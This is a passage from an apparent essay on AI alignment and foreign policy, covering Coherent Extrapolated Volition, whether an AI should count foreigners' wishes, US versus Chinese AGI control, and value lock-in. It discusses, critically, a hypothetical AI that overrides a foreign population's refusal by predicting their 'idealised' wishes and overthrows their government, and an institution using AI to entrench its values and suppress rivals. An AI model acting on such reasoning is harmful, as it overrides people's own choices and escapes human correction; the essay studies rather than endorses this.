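People sometimes want things because they are mistaken about the facts. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour reveals, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. He thought only true preferences should count.

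*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a more ambitious version of this idea to AI. It proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would then act where these idealised wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Similarly, many Americans supported invading Iraq because they mistakenly believed it had weapons of mass destruction. In another example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. An AI that considered what Fred would want if he were the person he hopes to become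 would not count his wish to kill Steve.

#### Who wins when idealised wishes conflict

Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something should also take less agreement than making it happen. By these standards, the invented public's 60 votes for free force would probably not be enough, since half come from people who barely care and the 40 objectors care a lot.

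Later in the same text, however, Yudkowsky decided against building these rules in from the start, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. They might still be good rules for a society to live under, but a foreign society could not count on them for protection if they were not built in.

The idealised wishes of different peoples may also never agree, as LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out. Well-informed people can still want something unethical. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. Learning more could even make a promoter keener to impose. If she found out exactly what happened in a foreign prison, her V might rise from 6 to 10.

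#### Idealising the people who refuse

An AI could also base its decision on what people in the society it wanted to change would want if they knew more. If it predicted that better-informed Iranians would welcome an American-style government, it might treat their present refusal as a mistake and conclude that imposing one would not override their wishes at all. It could then overthrow their government while believing that it had respected those wishes.

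Yudkowsky warned people against treating each other like this. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept his answer, because humans are bad at predicting each other's idealised wishes and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, which might predict those wishes much better. But a mistake by an AI could affect a whole country, and the people it had misjudged might have no way to correct it.

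Harsanyi insisted that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, but acknowledged in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that anyone estimating her informed preferences has to rely on his own information. Two observers with different information will reach different answers. An AI trained mostly on American texts could easily conclude that well-informed Iranians would think like Americans, and one trained mostly on Chinese texts could conclude that they would think like Chinese people.

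### Whether to count foreigners

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider the wishes of all humanity. He thought programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over whose wishes an AI would follow.

His main argument is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but they know he wouldn't listen. The best advice he might accept is to include everyone in the world. If the programmers are cautious enough to see that they might also be wrong, they should follow the same advice. An American who would want a Chinese developer to include Americans has a similar reason to include Chinese people.

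The argument works only on developers who doubt themselves and want a rule others could accept. Many governments would be happy with a rule that favoured their own citizens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI serving all of humanity impartially is politically infeasible, because building one would go against the incentives of every developer that realistically could. Those incentives give us reason to expect that foreigners will be left out, but they don't justify leaving them out.

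Counting even a few foreigners could change the decision in the example. The public's total gain from free force is only 6, so seven foreigners who each lost 1 would outweigh it if they counted as much as citizens. The average split in the 60-country survey of altruistic universalism gives a foreigner 0.6 times the weight of a compatriot, and at that weight it would take 11 foreigners.

Counting foreigners doesn't always favour leaving them alone, because they may disagree with each other. Suppose the other country also has 100 people, of whom 80 would lose 3 each from the change and 20 would gain 10 each, perhaps because they were in prison for blasphemy. The net loss would be 40, so the AI would not act. If instead 25 people gained and 75 lost, the net gain would be 25, and the AI would override a refusal by three-quarters of the population. A public that wanted to rule this out would have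 to give the other society a right to refuse, and then decide whether the prisoners had any right to be rescued from that society.

### American or Chinese control

People who argue about which country should lead in AI often assume that the winner's values will spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety rules would have a negligible effect on the race.

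People who live in neither the United States nor China have a different stake in the outcome. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online forum post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under an artificial general intelligence (AGI) controlled by either government. An AGI is an AI that can do any task at least as well as a person.

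Commenters who preferred American control pointed to elections, courts and a free press, which could stop a leader from misusing AI, and to Chinese repression in Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. One who preferred Chinese control expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally. Another thought many Americans believe they know what is good for other people. Someone replied that this belief also makes Americans think about what they can provide for the rest of the world. The same person had met people in China who were puzzled that a country would not put itself first.

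If that impression is right, a non-citizen would have to choose between a power more likely to both help and convert her and one more likely to do neither. The impression comes from only one person's experience, but it roughly fits the surveys, in which Chinese respondents shared less with strangers than Americans did and showed limited interest in exporting their system.

Most of these arguments compare governments, but an AI that served the Chinese Communist Party could behave very differently from one that served the Chinese public. The same is true of an American president and the American public. Elections help Americans correct their government, but foreigners can't vote in them.

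*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post from June 2026, argues for worrying less about China because a party determined to keep power has a strong motive to stop an AI from escaping its control. It also cites China's refusal of advanced American chips, and court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, as evidence that China is willing to slow down. One commenter doubted that American control would mean democratic control, because a president with a powerful enough AI could entrench himself just as a Chinese leader could.

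The stakes are lower if no country can stay far ahead. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage. If several countries had similar AI, each could resist the others, and imposing values would again be expensive and uncertain.

### Locking values in

A country that gained a lasting advantage might be able to fix its values in place. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, whether those values required democratic decisions or reverence for a particular religion.

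The argument has three steps. First, computers can store detailed values without losing information by making many copies and correcting errors. Second, AI systems could do all of the institution's work, so it would no longer depend on people whose loyalties might change. Third, if the institution were much stronger than everyone else, it could watch for rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons or becoming a competing power.

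The institution would also need to prevent its own values from drifting. When it faced an unfamiliar decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it what to do, or have many copies vote. An extreme version could ban philosophical discussion that might change its values. All of this assumes that developers learn to give an AI the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* argues only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

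If an AI locked in the public's wishes, the timing of the poll would matter a great deal. An AI that locked in Republicans' wishes just before the raid on Caracas would treat foreign dictators differently from one that did so just after, and the difference could last for many centuries.

A more flexible design would have the AI keep asking living citizens what they want. The public could then change its mind about other societies, as Americans did about Iraq. But the AI would still consult only that public, unless the public chose to include others. People in a country the AI had changed by force, and their grandchildren, could come to hate their new government without having their opinions counted.
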